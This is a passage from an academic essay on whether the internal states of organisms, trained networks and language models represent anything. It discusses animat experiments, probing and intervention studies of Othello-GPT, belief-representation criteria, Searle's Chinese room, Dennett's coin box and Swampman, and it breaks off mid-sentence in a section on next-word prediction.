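We still can't conclude that it works the way an aunt does. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses systems between the two. A plain table for translating English into French might pair "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*, but have no entry for "kitty". A fuzzy table that compared pairs of letters would match "kitty" to "kitten", because both contain *ki*, *it* and *tt*, and would give *chaton*. Yetman argues that such a system uses representations, because it compares each input with stored features. But the features in this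 example are pairs of letters, so the table can give a translation appropriate to kittens without anything inside it being about kittens.

### Two evolved networks

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Larissa Albantakis (2017) contrasts systems that researchers have actually made. Animats are simulated organisms that live on a 16-by-36 grid. Blocks fall towards them one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. It has up to two sensors, which detect a block above them at any height, and two motors, which move it sideways. Up to four hidden elements, each on or off, can connect the sensors to the motors.

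The animats began with no connections. In each generation, those that caught and avoided the most blocks correctly had the most influence on the next, and random mutations changed their wiring. Of 50 separate populations, each run for 60,000 generations, 13 ended with animats that made no mistakes. In six of the 13, the networks had developed recurrent connections, which let signals return to elements they have already passed through, while the other seven reached a perfect score without them.

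Albantakis compares two of the perfect networks. In one, signals travel only forwards, from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also affect each other. An observer can't tell from their scores which network is which.

This is a weaker result than Block's machine would provide, because two systems can get the same score by behaving differently. The animats with perfect scores used various strategies, so a close observer might be able to tell some of them apart. The animats evolved more integrated networks when they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, a task that takes more memory. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) say that integrated networks did better because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections. As with the list of conversations,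 we can infer more about the inside of a system from its behaviour when the task is hard and the system is small.

Albantakis also concludes from integrated information theory, which is mainly a theory of consciousness, that only a system that forms a single entity with its own boundary could have goals that mean something to it. The theory assigns each system a quantity, Φ, roughly the least information about its own past and future states that would be lost by dividing it in two. In a network whose signals only travel forwards, at least one part receives no signals from the rest, so Φ is zero. Albantakis considers such a network only a collection of switches, whereas the two hidden elements that affect each other do form a single entity. She doesn't claim that such a small network has goals of this kind.

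The experiment doesn't test that conclusion. The theory gives the first network a Φ of zero because of its wiring, however well or badly the animat performs. Someone who rejects the theory can accept all the results. A supporter of Millikan might treat the two animats alike, because similar selection shaped both. So even when we can see that two systems differ inside, we need a further reason to think the difference affects whether their states are about anything.

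Albantakis also reports estimates of how much information an animat's internal states carried about the blocks beyond what its sensors were detecting. In a similar task, even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They seem to have done the task with very little stored information about the blocks. Albantakis adds that the measure doesn't show whether the network uses even that much.

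### Doing the job of a representation

William Ramsey's job description challenge is a suggestion about what to look for inside a system. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain what the state does that makes it one. Tonneau (2011) reviews the book in *Metaphor and Truth*.

Ramsey imagines a biologist who says that an organ contains a pump, but who then explains that this pump only absorbs a certain chemical. A pump has to move something from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge. Ramsey thinks that researchers in much of cognitive science make the same mistake with representations. They call a state a representation because it responds reliably to something outside the system and helps to cause behaviour, but that makes it only a causal relay, like the firing pin in a gun.

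Choosing a state because of what it responds to doesn't turn a relay into a representation either. Ramsey supposes that he plants a tree in his garden for shade. The length of its shadow depends on the position of the sun, and he planted the tree because of that dependence, but the shadow doesn't represent the sun's position, because he uses it only to keep cool. If he marked the lawn and told the time from the shadow, it would serve a different function.

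Ramsey accepts internal models as genuine representations. If a rat finds its way through a maze by using a brain structure that corresponds to the maze, the structure stands in for the maze while the rat works out its route. The same structure may correspond to many other things, but Ramsey says it represents the maze because that is what the rat is trying to get through.

Tonneau doubts that Ramsey's argument is enough. A person who uses a map knows about both the map and the town, and can compare them. Nothing in the rat's brain reads its map in this way. Tonneau thinks that if "using" a state just means that the state causes suitable behaviour, the internal model is no more a representation than the relay is.

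We can describe use without assuming an inner reader. Suppose we could alter the rat's map so that it showed one corridor as blocked. If the rat used the map, it should take the best detour around that corridor, and a different detour if it started from somewhere else. A firing pin has no comparable range of effects, because it can only fire the gun or not. On this view, we can test for use by changing the state and seeing whether behaviour changes in the way we would expect from its supposed content.

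### Information, usability and use

Many scientists ask for less than this when they call something a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort scientists' uses of the term into three levels. At the first level, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. At the second, the information also has to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. At the third, the state has to affect what the system or some later part of it does.

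They illustrate the difference with a rat looking for food in a maze. A state in its brain may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls. This information isn't useful for solving the maze, because texture doesn't affect the route. It becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. Even then, the information may be in a format the rest of the brain can't use, or the rat may never act on it.

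Their other main example is glasses with prisms that flip the image reaching the eyes. Someone who has just put them on may reach to the left for an object on the right. Flipping an image loses nothing, so this person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. If representing were only carrying information, we could not say that the glasses make someone misrepresent the world. At the third level, we can say that a visual state produced a reach suited to an object on the left. Baker and colleagues add that the error might instead lie in how the brain uses the state, because the system that controls reaching still handles the information as it did before the glasses.

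Baker and colleagues don't think the third level is best for every purpose. An engineer who wants a paralysed person to control a robotic arm needs brain activity that carries information about the intended movement, whether or not that activity moves any muscle. The third level also leaves out states that will matter only later. For example, someone may memorise the sound of a foreign phrase long before they know the language well enough to respond to it. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally asked visitors to their poster which level the visitors had in mind when thinking about representations, and which when publishing. Some used a lower level when publishing than when thinking, but nobody used a higher one.

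Some disputes about representation may therefore come from differences of purpose, but not all of them do. Burge and Millikan both want to explain what the magnetic bacterium does, and they still disagree about whether it represents anything. To explain behaviour, we need to know which states the system uses.

### Reading a state and then changing it

Researchers usually begin by decoding. They record many internal states together with the feature of interest, and train a separate program, called a probe, to predict the feature from the state alone. If the probe does well on new cases, the states carry information about the feature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something only required carrying information about it, nothing in particular would prevent language models from representing the world.

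A probe's score can make this information sound more complete than it is. Yetman measures information by how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* given *Y*).

*H* is uncertainty in bits. If a light is equally likely to be on or off, our uncertainty about it is 1 bit. A probe that is always right removes the whole bit, while one that is right three times in four, whether the light is on or off, leaves about 0.81 bits and removes only about 0.19.

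Even a perfect probe shows only that an internal state carries the information. To find out whether the system uses it, researchers have to change the state. The electrical stimulation that made toads hunt when there was no prey was a rough experiment of this kind. In a more precise one, monkeys watch a field of moving dots and judge the overall direction of movement. Baker and colleagues say that interventions on MT, an area of the visual cortex, affect these judgements, and that this is a crucial part of the case that MT represents the direction of motion.

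In an invented example, a monkey chooses "up" on 50 trials out of 100 when the dots have no overall direction. With the same display, stimulating a group of cells that fire most strongly for upward movement raises this to 75. Without stimulation, the monkey also chooses "up" on 75 trials when 10 per cent of the dots move upwards together, so the stimulation has about the same effect as 10 per cent upward movement. If the firing represents upward movement, the same stimulation should roughly cancel the effect of 10 per cent of the dots moving *downwards*, and the monkey should again choose "up" on about 50 trials.

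The stimulation might just be pushing the monkey's eyes upwards. To check, the experimenters could train the monkey to answer "up" by looking at a red spot and "down" by looking at a green one, and keep swapping the spots' positions. A push on the eyes would favour whichever spot was higher, but a change in how the motion looked would favour the red spot wherever it was.

### A network that learned Othello

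Researchers can control an artificial network much more precisely than a brain. The standard example is a small network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network learned to predict legal next moves from millions of games, each given as a list of moves. The researchers did not give it the rules or show it a board.

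At its best, Othello-GPT predicted a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues trained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, it still reached 99.98 per cent on ordinary games. Yetman takes this to show that the network wasn't looking up games it had seen.

Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), they reported accuracies of 0.88 to 0.98 for nonlinear probes, which can combine the network's activations in complicated ways. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, reached 0.76 to 0.79. This gap raised the worry, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, that the nonlinear probes might have been computing the board state themselves.

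Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes did better if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Simple arithmetic shows why. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *b* be 1 if Black is about to move and 0 if White is.

| *m* | *b* | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
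| 1 | 1 | Black |
| 0 | 0 | Black |
| 1 | 0 | White |
| 0 | 1 | White |

A linear probe gives each disc a score, *pm* + *qb*, and classifies the disc as black if the score is above some threshold. The two black rows score *p* + *q* and 0, and the two white rows score *p* and *q*. Both pairs add up to *p* + *q*, so the black scores can't both be above the threshold while the white scores are both below it. If the network keeps track of *m* and *b*, a linear probe can read off whose disc it is but not its colour, even though *m* and *b* together determine the colour.

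High accuracy can also mislead because much of an Othello board is easy to guess. Someone who remembered which player had placed a disc on each square, but ignored colour changes, would get all the empty squares right and many of the occupied ones. *How High Is 0.6?* compares the probes with simple summaries of this kind and concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

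The next step was to alter the board. Suppose Black is about to move and the first five squares of the top row are as follows.

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual board | empty | white | white | black | empty |
| Edited board | empty | white | white | white | empty |

On the actual board, Black can play A1 because the move traps the discs on B1 and C1. If the disc on D1 were white, A1 would trap nothing in this row. So if the network uses its state for D1 as a record of the disc there, changing that state should make it stop predicting A1 (assuming that A1 traps nothing in another direction), even though it received the same list of moves. Li and colleagues made changes of this kind, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

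With linear probes the change is simple. The probe's weights for "D1 is yours" form a direction, *w*, in the space of the network's activations, *h*. The experimenters add some multiple of it:

new *h* = *h* + γ*w*.

The number γ sets the strength of the push. In *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on several versions of the rules, the researchers set γ to 5 and push at all eight layers at once. They acknowledge that this may be more than is needed. A very strong push could put a network into a state it never enters in an ordinary game, so its response might not show how it normally works.

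An intervention can also be too weak. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that changing a single layer of the Othello network had some of the expected effect, but that changing several worked better. It suggests that the layers gradually build a representation of the board while also using it. If so, failing to change behaviour by editing one layer is poor evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

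Other researchers have asked whether the finding depends on the original network or on probes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The paper suggests that probing itself may have produced part of the earlier evidence, but argues that its own method more directly supports the claim that the models represent the board internally.

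### What a network's state would have to do

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding set out three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input:

- the activations carry information about the property
- the network uses that information to perform its task
- the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

There is a good case that the Othello network meets the first two. Finding errors that no experimenter had caused would help with the third. The released version of the network predicts an illegal move in 34 of 58,992 positions. *How High Is 0.6?* also reports that the network's accuracy falls to 98.67 per cent after a pass, when a player has no legal move and misses a turn. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the network may lose track of whose turn it is. If the probes showed every disc as belonging to the wrong player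 at those moments, and the illegal moves would have been legal for the other player, we could explain the errors as misrepresentations of the board. The rats whose brain cells fired as if the animals were in a different arm of the maze are a similar case.

Yetman accepts versions of the first two criteria but leaves out the third. He imagines using a map of Toronto with its compass pointing the wrong way. The map is accurate, but he reliably gets lost. A map that is right only about the highways, on the other hand, is good enough for a driver who never leaves them. These examples show that a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure. They don't show that something incapable of being inaccurate could be a representation, because both maps could be wrong about Toronto, and the highway map is wrong about everything but the highways.

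Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state of a language model to count as something like a belief. The state must mark sentences as true or false, and it can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. *Accuracy* means the state usually marks sentences correctly on subjects the model should know about. *Coherence* means it marks a sentence and its negation as opposites, and marks different wordings of one claim the same way. *Uniformity* means the same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* means the state helps determine what the model writes, as a belief guides what a person does.

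Herrmann and Levinstein had found earlier that a probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects truth. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein added negative sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected something that matched truth only in sentences without negations.

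One proposed test of whether a model uses the internal state that supposedly marks a claim as true is to change that state and see whether the model does worse. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If we shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state. This test is harder than the one for Othello because we don't know everything the model is doing. For example, a model that tries to deceive us needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will use them to write something different.

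Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements would be too strict as a general test of meaning. A robin's state could be right or wrong about a worm even if the robin had nothing corresponding to the negation of a sentence. They also say that uniformity is partly a requirement for our benefit, because it makes a model's beliefs easier to find.

### Used, but as what?

An intervention can show that a system uses a state without showing exactly what the state is about. Baker and colleagues give the example of a frog and its prey. If we stimulated the right cells in the frog's brain, it would snap, but we would expect that whether the cells' activity means food or small moving objects. An intervention can decide between two contents only if we would expect different behaviour under each.

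In the Othello network, the state for D1 might mean that there is an opponent's disc on D1, or only that A1 is not a legal move. If it means there is a disc, changing it should change whether some moves along D1's column and diagonals are legal, as well as affecting A1. In *MetaOthello*, a probe trained under one set of rules could steer the network almost as well when it was playing by another. This suggests that the state is about where the discs are, since which moves are legal depends on the rules.

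It is harder to tell whether the state means "there is an opponent's disc on D1" or "the moves so far are of the kind that leave an opponent's disc on D1". Under either reading, the network should make exactly the same predictions, however the experimenters alter the state. The choice between them depends on whether the states of a network that has only ever received text can be about anything other than text.

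The meaning of a language model's mark of truth may be easier to determine. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the mark could instead mean that a sentence is true and easy to check online, or that most people in the West believe it. Researchers could check how the model marks true sentences that most people reject. They could then change the mark and ask the model whether the sentence is true and whether most people believe it. If only the first answer changed, they would have some evidence that the mark was about truth.

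## Should organisms and machines face the same test?

Some of the requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein set for language models make no sense for a robin, which doesn't use sentences. Requirements can reasonably differ between systems that do different things, but some philosophers think that being alive, or being a machine, matters in itself. If they are right, two systems with the same internal organisation could differ in whether their states are about anything. The test could be stricter for organisms, stricter for machines, or the same for both.

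### What an organism ought to find

The case for being stricter with organisms starts from their needs. A king penguin has to find its own chick, a task natural selection gave it regardless of what anyone wants. If it feeds a stranger's chick, it has failed, however skilfully it does so. A torpedo has no needs, and its makers wanted it to hit ships, so it succeeds if it hits one. On this view, an organism's state has to identify the right thing, while a machine's state only has to get the machine to its target.

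The view that organisms and machines should face different tests doesn't seem to have a published defender, but it is worth testing because it fits how people talk about torpedoes and penguins. It fits other machines badly. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face has to reject everyone else's, which is as demanding as the penguin's task. If it unlocks for the owner's brother, it has made a mistake by its makers' standard. A hawk, by contrast, can take any starling. How precisely a system must identify its target depends on its task, and both design and natural selection can produce systems with demanding tasks or easy ones.

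Makers can also set a task more precisely than natural selection does. An engineer can specify that a coin box must accept only United States quarters, and we can look up her specification. Natural selection leaves no such record for the frog, so philosophers still argue about whether it snaps at flies, food or small moving things.

Another mistake in the argument is treating a harder task as a stricter test for meaning. A demanding task gives an animal more ways to fail, but doesn't make it harder for its states to be about something. On Millikan's view, the same history makes the penguin's task demanding and gives the penguin's states their content.

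### Borrowed meaning

Many more people have defended being stricter with machines, and John Searle is the best known of them. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. To Chinese readers, the answers look as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running a program does the same, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

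In *Intentionality and Presence*, Fasching (2012) describes Searle's view that a computer's outputs have meaning only for people, who built it so that they could interpret what it produces. Our own thoughts can't get their meaning that way. If a thought were about rain only because someone interpreted it that way, the interpreter's thought would need another interpreter, and so on without end. Some states must therefore have meaning without anyone interpreting them. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality and holds that only conscious minds have it.

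The regress of interpreters is real, but natural selection could stop it, as could consciousness. Natural selection doesn't interpret anything, so if Millikan is right that selection gives states their content, no further interpreter is needed.

An early reply to Searle was to put the computer inside a robot, so that cameras would affect the computer's internal states and those states would guide the robot's movements. Searle answered that the computer would still have only symbols. The links between symbols and things would give the symbols meaning *for the computer* only if the computer knew about those links, and that knowledge would itself be a meaningful state.

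This demands more of the robot than most people would demand of a robin, which knows nothing about the links between worms and its brain. Searle needs another difference between them, and the one he gives is that the robot isn't conscious. Fasching agrees that consciousness is what matters. He argues that being conscious means that something is present to someone, and that causal connections between objects, however many, don't amount to this. But then the test is the same for everything, and machines fail it only if they are not conscious. A strict version would also exclude much of what psychologists study in people, such as how sleepers sense their limbs without noticing.

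A different objection, from Allen, is that Searle doesn't say which chemical properties of the brain are necessary for intentionality or why they should be. Searle compares intentionality with digestion, suggesting that intentionality depends on the chemistry of the brain as digestion depends on the chemistry of the gut. But we know why the chemistry matters for digestion. Searle also refuses to count any performance in a Turing test as evidence, so Allen says that nothing an artificial system could do would convince Searle.

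It also matters whether a machine's designer supplied the meanings of its internal states or only its purpose. Shea notes that an entry in a database may mean whatever its programmer intends it to mean. But when a designer supplies only a purpose, what each internal state represents depends on how the system achieves that purpose. Trained networks are usually of this second kind. Nobody decided what the activations of the Othello network would stand for. Researchers looked for black and white discs before they found that "mine" and "yours" worked better, so the network's makers, who gave it its task, can't also have given it those meanings.

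### The gaming problem

In 2023, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch gave a reason for testing some machines differently for sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure, that doesn't depend on what the machines are made of. Biologists look for behavioural signs of pain in animals. Hermit crabs, for example, sometimes leave their shells after an electric shock, but fewer do so when the shell is of a kind they prefer, which suggests that they are weighing something unpleasant against the value of the shell. A language model can also produce signs of pain, because its training text is full of people describing what they feel and what they would give up to avoid it. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. A system trained on human behaviour can satisfy our criteria by reproducing the behaviour they were based on, whether or not it has feelings or is trying to deceive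 anyone.

Suppose a model writes that it thought the shop was open but now sees that it was wrong. This would be good evidence of the grasp of error that Davidson required if a person wrote it, but it is much weaker evidence from a model, which may be reproducing a kind of sentence that people often write. Similarly, a model's apology for a mistake doesn't show that it has compared two of its states and found a conflict.

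Meaning is harder to fake than pain in one respect. To write convincingly about a burnt hand, a system needs to know what people with burnt hands say, and being in pain would not obviously help. But an internal state that corresponded to a town's layout would help a great deal in giving correct directions between any two junctions. A town with 1,000 junctions has 999,000 possible journeys (1,000 × 999), and very few of them will appear in any text, so a system that is right about nearly all of them can't just be repeating directions it has read. We still couldn't tell from its success whether the internal state is about the streets or about the way people describe them.

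Behaviour is weaker evidence of an internal state when the system learned from the very behaviour we are using as a sign. This is true of animals as well as machines. A parrot that says it is hungry has learned to say so from people, so we would check whether it eats before believing it.

In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) discuss the mirror test, which an animal passes by touching a mark on its body that it sees in a mirror. Someone could write a program that passed a version of this test without recognising itself. Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati, however, made a robot that learned to tell its own moving parts from other things in a mirror, without being programmed to act as if it recognised itself. Botelho and colleagues say we may be more willing to take this as a sign of self-awareness, but only because we know how the robot acquired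 the ability.

The gaming problem is a reason to collect different evidence about some machines, such as the results of intervening on their internal states. It doesn't show that a machine's states have to do more than an animal's to be about something.

### A coin box goes to Panama

Dennett holds that the internal states of organisms and machines have meaning in the same way, and that people resist this because they overrate their own case. In the 1980s he illustrated this with the coin box of an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the box into a certain state and is accepted, and a worthless disc of the right size, weight and metal puts it into the same state. We call accepting the disc a mistake only because the box's makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

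Dennett then has the box shipped to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 have a different design from American quarters but the same size, weight and metal, so the box responds to both coins in the same way. If a Panamanian drinks company uses the box to collect quarter-balboas, what counts as a mistake changes, although nothing inside the box has changed.

| What someone puts in | In the United States | In Panama |
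|---|---|---|
| A United States quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| A quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| A worthless disc | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett thinks that what the state means when the box first accepts a coin in Panama depends on why the box is there. If the company chose it because it would accept quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones soon will mean something if somebody notices that the box is useful and keeps it.

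Most people will accept that there is no deeper fact about what a coin box's internal states mean. Dennett compares the box with a man called Jones, who is taken to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species. When Jones sees one through a window, we could say that he wrongly believes it is a horse, or that he rightly believes it is one of the local animals. Philosophers such as Fodor and Searle think there must be a fact about which of these he believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there need be no deeper fact about Jones's belief than there is about the box's states.

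In support, he imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a giant robot to protect them. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and form alliances with other robots, all without help. Anyone who thinks machines only borrow their meaning must say this robot borrows all of its meaning from the sleeper. But natural selection, which has no thoughts or purposes, built animals in a similar way, as vehicles that carry genes into the next generation. If the robot's meaning is borrowed because the robot exists for the benefit of something else, then ours is borrowed too, from natural selection.

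The comparison is good, but "borrowed" is used in two senses. A word borrows its meaning from speakers who already mean something by it. Natural selection doesn't mean anything, so we can't have borrowed meaning from it in that sense. Dennett has shown that the meaning of our states may depend on facts outside us, such as our history, but not that it is borrowed. Someone can therefore agree with him about history and still say that meaning starts with us.

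It probably doesn't matter so much whether a designer or natural selection supplied the function. Suppose a company's computer sends coin boxes to different countries at random, keeps those that earn money and scraps the rest. A box that survived in Panama by accepting quarter-balboas would have its function through a kind of selection, even if nobody at the company had thought about those coins. A box next to it might have the same function because a manager chose it. It would be strange if only one of them could be wrong about a coin. Deliberate choice can shape organisms too. Breeders shaped how sheepdogs respond to sheep, but nobody concludes that a sheepdog sees sheep only in a sense borrowed from its breeders.

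Dretske accepted that an artefact could acquire meaning of its own, but only by learning after it was built. Fodor objected that this account requires a line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong, and that any such line is arbitrary. The objection is weaker for many artificial networks than for animals, because developers stop training the networks at a definite time.

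A single test for organisms and machines need not count the coin box's internal states as meaningful. Shea would probably exclude the box for the same reason as the magnetic bacterium, since each always detects its target by the same few physical properties.

### Bacteria and software

Some defenders of a stricter test for machines base it on life rather than consciousness. A bacterium that swims towards sugar needs the sugar to stay alive, so the sugar matters to the bacterium itself. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argue that meaning has to arise from a metabolism in this way, and that any meaning a programmer builds into a machine will be arbitrary from the machine's point of view.

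Botelho and colleagues argue that bacteria have no stronger claim to meaningful internal states than software does. A bacterium's behaviour at any moment follows from its state and the physical forces acting on it, just as a program's behaviour follows from its state and its instructions. If the meaning of the program's behaviour exists only in the observer's head, the same is true of the bacterium's. They say that goals may be only abstractions that help observers understand complicated behaviour.

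This is a good reply to anyone who excludes programs merely because they follow rules. However, Botelho and colleagues accept that human behaviour also comes from rule-following mechanisms, so following rules can't show that a system has no goals unless people have none either. The reply also doesn't remove the difference that Froese and Ziemke care about, because a bacterium that finds no food will die whether or not anyone is watching.

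If goals existed only for observers, Searle's regress would also return. An observer who attributes a goal to a bacterium has a thought about the bacterium, and that thought can't get its meaning from another observer. Botelho and colleagues propose that a system can be its own observer. Their example is a robot that welds panels to car doors and then fits the doors to cars. At first it has no record of its goals. By observing its own actions, it works out that it behaves as if it wanted the panels welded and the doors fitted. It also works out that it has to weld first, because it can't weld a panel once the door is on the car. A broken welding station then counts as bad from the robot's point of view, while the car's paint doesn't matter to it. Botelho and colleagues call such meanings "cold" because the robot need not feel anything.

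But the robot's record of its goals already has to be about the robot and the doors, so it can't be the source of all meaning. It explains only how things can matter to a system by a standard the system itself recognises. Botelho and colleagues say clearly that bacteria don't meet this condition, and a robin may not meet it either.

### Trees, thermostats and monkeys

Allen recommends comparing people, animals and machines before deciding what intentionality is. He points out that chemists studied gold long before they knew about atomic structure. They sorted samples by properties such as colour, hardness and density, then revised the classification as they learned more. If they had defined gold by its colour and hardness at the start, they would have settled a question they still needed to investigate. He treats philosophical theories as similar first attempts at sorting.

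He discusses three theories of when a state is about something: when it helps to control behaviour, when it has the right kind of biological history, or when the system can tell if the state is misleading. They classify the same cases differently. One of his examples is a report that African acacias release ethylene gas when antelope browse on them, and that within ten minutes trees up to 50 yards downwind start making more of a substance that can kill the antelope. On Millikan's theory the gas is about the browsing, because it evolved to carry this warning.

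| System | Its states control what it does | They have a biological function | It can detect some of its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Acacia | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Vervet monkey | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Exact copy of a person, formed by chance | Yes | No | Yes |

Only one of the three tests, the one that requires a biological history, excludes all machines. It also excludes a flesh-and-blood being that lacks such a history.

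### Should history matter?

Davidson introduced the chance copy in 1987 and called it Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and starts writing philosophy. Davidson held that it couldn't really recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and that it couldn't mean anything by the word "house", because it had never learned the word.

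Millikan accepts that Swampman would have no beliefs or desires at first, although he might be conscious. She argues that human beings are a historical kind, defined by common descent. Swampman isn't descended from anyone, so what we know about human beings could be true of him only by accident.

Shea finds this reply incomplete. People also fall when they step off cliffs, and Swampman would fall for the same reason. Some generalisations about people depend on what they are like now, and Millikan hasn't explained why those about beliefs depend on ancestry. Anyone who expected Swampman to put the kettle on because he wanted tea would usually be right. Allen observes that how likely he is to end a sentence with a full stop doesn't depend on whether he came into existence two seconds earlier, so a science that aims only to predict behaviour may have little use for history.

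Shea's own argument for history concerns simpler systems, like the machine described earlier that travels along a line to a charging point. He also imagines two machines assembled by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser just as reliably reaches slightly too far to one side, so objects bounce off the edge of its hand. If whatever a system reliably does counted as success, Misser would succeed when it missed and fail when it accidentally caught something. But once catching things has helped to train Catcher's movements, missing counts as a failure for Catcher, even if an accident makes it miss as reliably as Misser does.

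Shea holds that learning can supply this history quickly, so Swampman would soon acquire it. His account does not cover conscious thought, so he also allows that a copy of a whole person might have meaningful thoughts from the start.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, thinks that even less history is enough. His Swampman is a copy of Lalor that forms just as Lalor is about to brush away a fly, so the copy's hand starts to move too. If a fly happens to be in front of Swampman as well, his eyes follow it and it keeps his hand moving. Lalor says that by then Swampman's state is about the fly. If something moved Swampman to a different planet at every instant, with a different kind of insect on each, his states would be about none of the insects, because he would never stay in contact with any one environment long enough.

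Contact explains how Swampman's state could be connected to flies rather than to similar insects elsewhere, but it explains less well how the state could be wrong. If he first waves at a floating seed, nothing in his history yet makes this a mistake, whereas Catcher's training sets a standard it can fail to meet.

Shea's view is easier to accept for Swampman, whose states would lack meaning only briefly, than for some machines. Suppose a disc fault happened to produce exactly the numbers that make up a trained network. This accidental network would answer questions in the same way as a real copy. The real copy inherits a history of training, much as an animal inherits a history of selection, but the accidental network has no such history and will never acquire one by learning unless someone trains it further. Without that training, its states would, on Shea's account, represent nothing until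 someone chose to use it for its answers, which might never happen.

### The next word or the world?

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use Swampman to ask whether language models could have meaningful states. A theory based only on evolutionary history would rule this out. Landau and Keren think Shea's theory leaves the question open, because training is also a history in which only some ways of responding survive.

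To apply the theory to a language model, we have to know what the model learned to do. It may have learned to predict the next word, or to answer questions about the world. If we judged the model only by its makers' target, we could just check whether it predicted the right word. If Searle is right, neither task is a target for the model itself. The question is most interesting if organisms and machines face the same test, since a language model's success may then depend on states that are about more than text.

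Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the signal with coconuts, which it has never encountered.

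Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, looks for a way to avoid this problem. He considers only models whose inputs and outputs are all text. Their internal states can still share a structure with things outside text. For example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words for similar colours produced similar patterns of activation in three such models. The match with people's perception of colour was modest but better than chance.

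A match of this kind is only a start, because it could be a coincidence. It could also be a side effect of people using the words "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, in which case the model might be relying only on that usage.

Landau and Keren raise a similar objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities inside different models. Two models are aligned if, for example, both represent *cat* and *dog* as similar and *cat* and *car* as different, even if their activations have nothing else in common. Alignment increased as models became larger and more capable, and it appeared between models of text and models of images. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models were converging on the structure of reality.

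Landau and Keren reply that two models can organise their inputs alike without our knowing what either of them represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. After correcting for this, Gröger and colleagues found that much of the apparent alignment disappeared, though some smaller-scale similarities remained. If these hold between text and images, word statistics alone can't easily explain them, since one of the models was trained only on images. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write, so the similarities may reflect human interests more than the structure of reality.

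Williams thinks we can narrow the possibilities by asking what counts as success for the model. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but correctly predicts what most people would write. Williams decides whether the model has succeeded by looking at which results shaped its behaviour during training.

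Most models begin with pre-training, in which they predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Training reduces a penalty that depends on the probability *p* the model gave to the word that actually came next, usually −ln *p*. Suppose, to take invented figures, that people complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time and with "Sydney" 20 per cent of the time. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average penalty of

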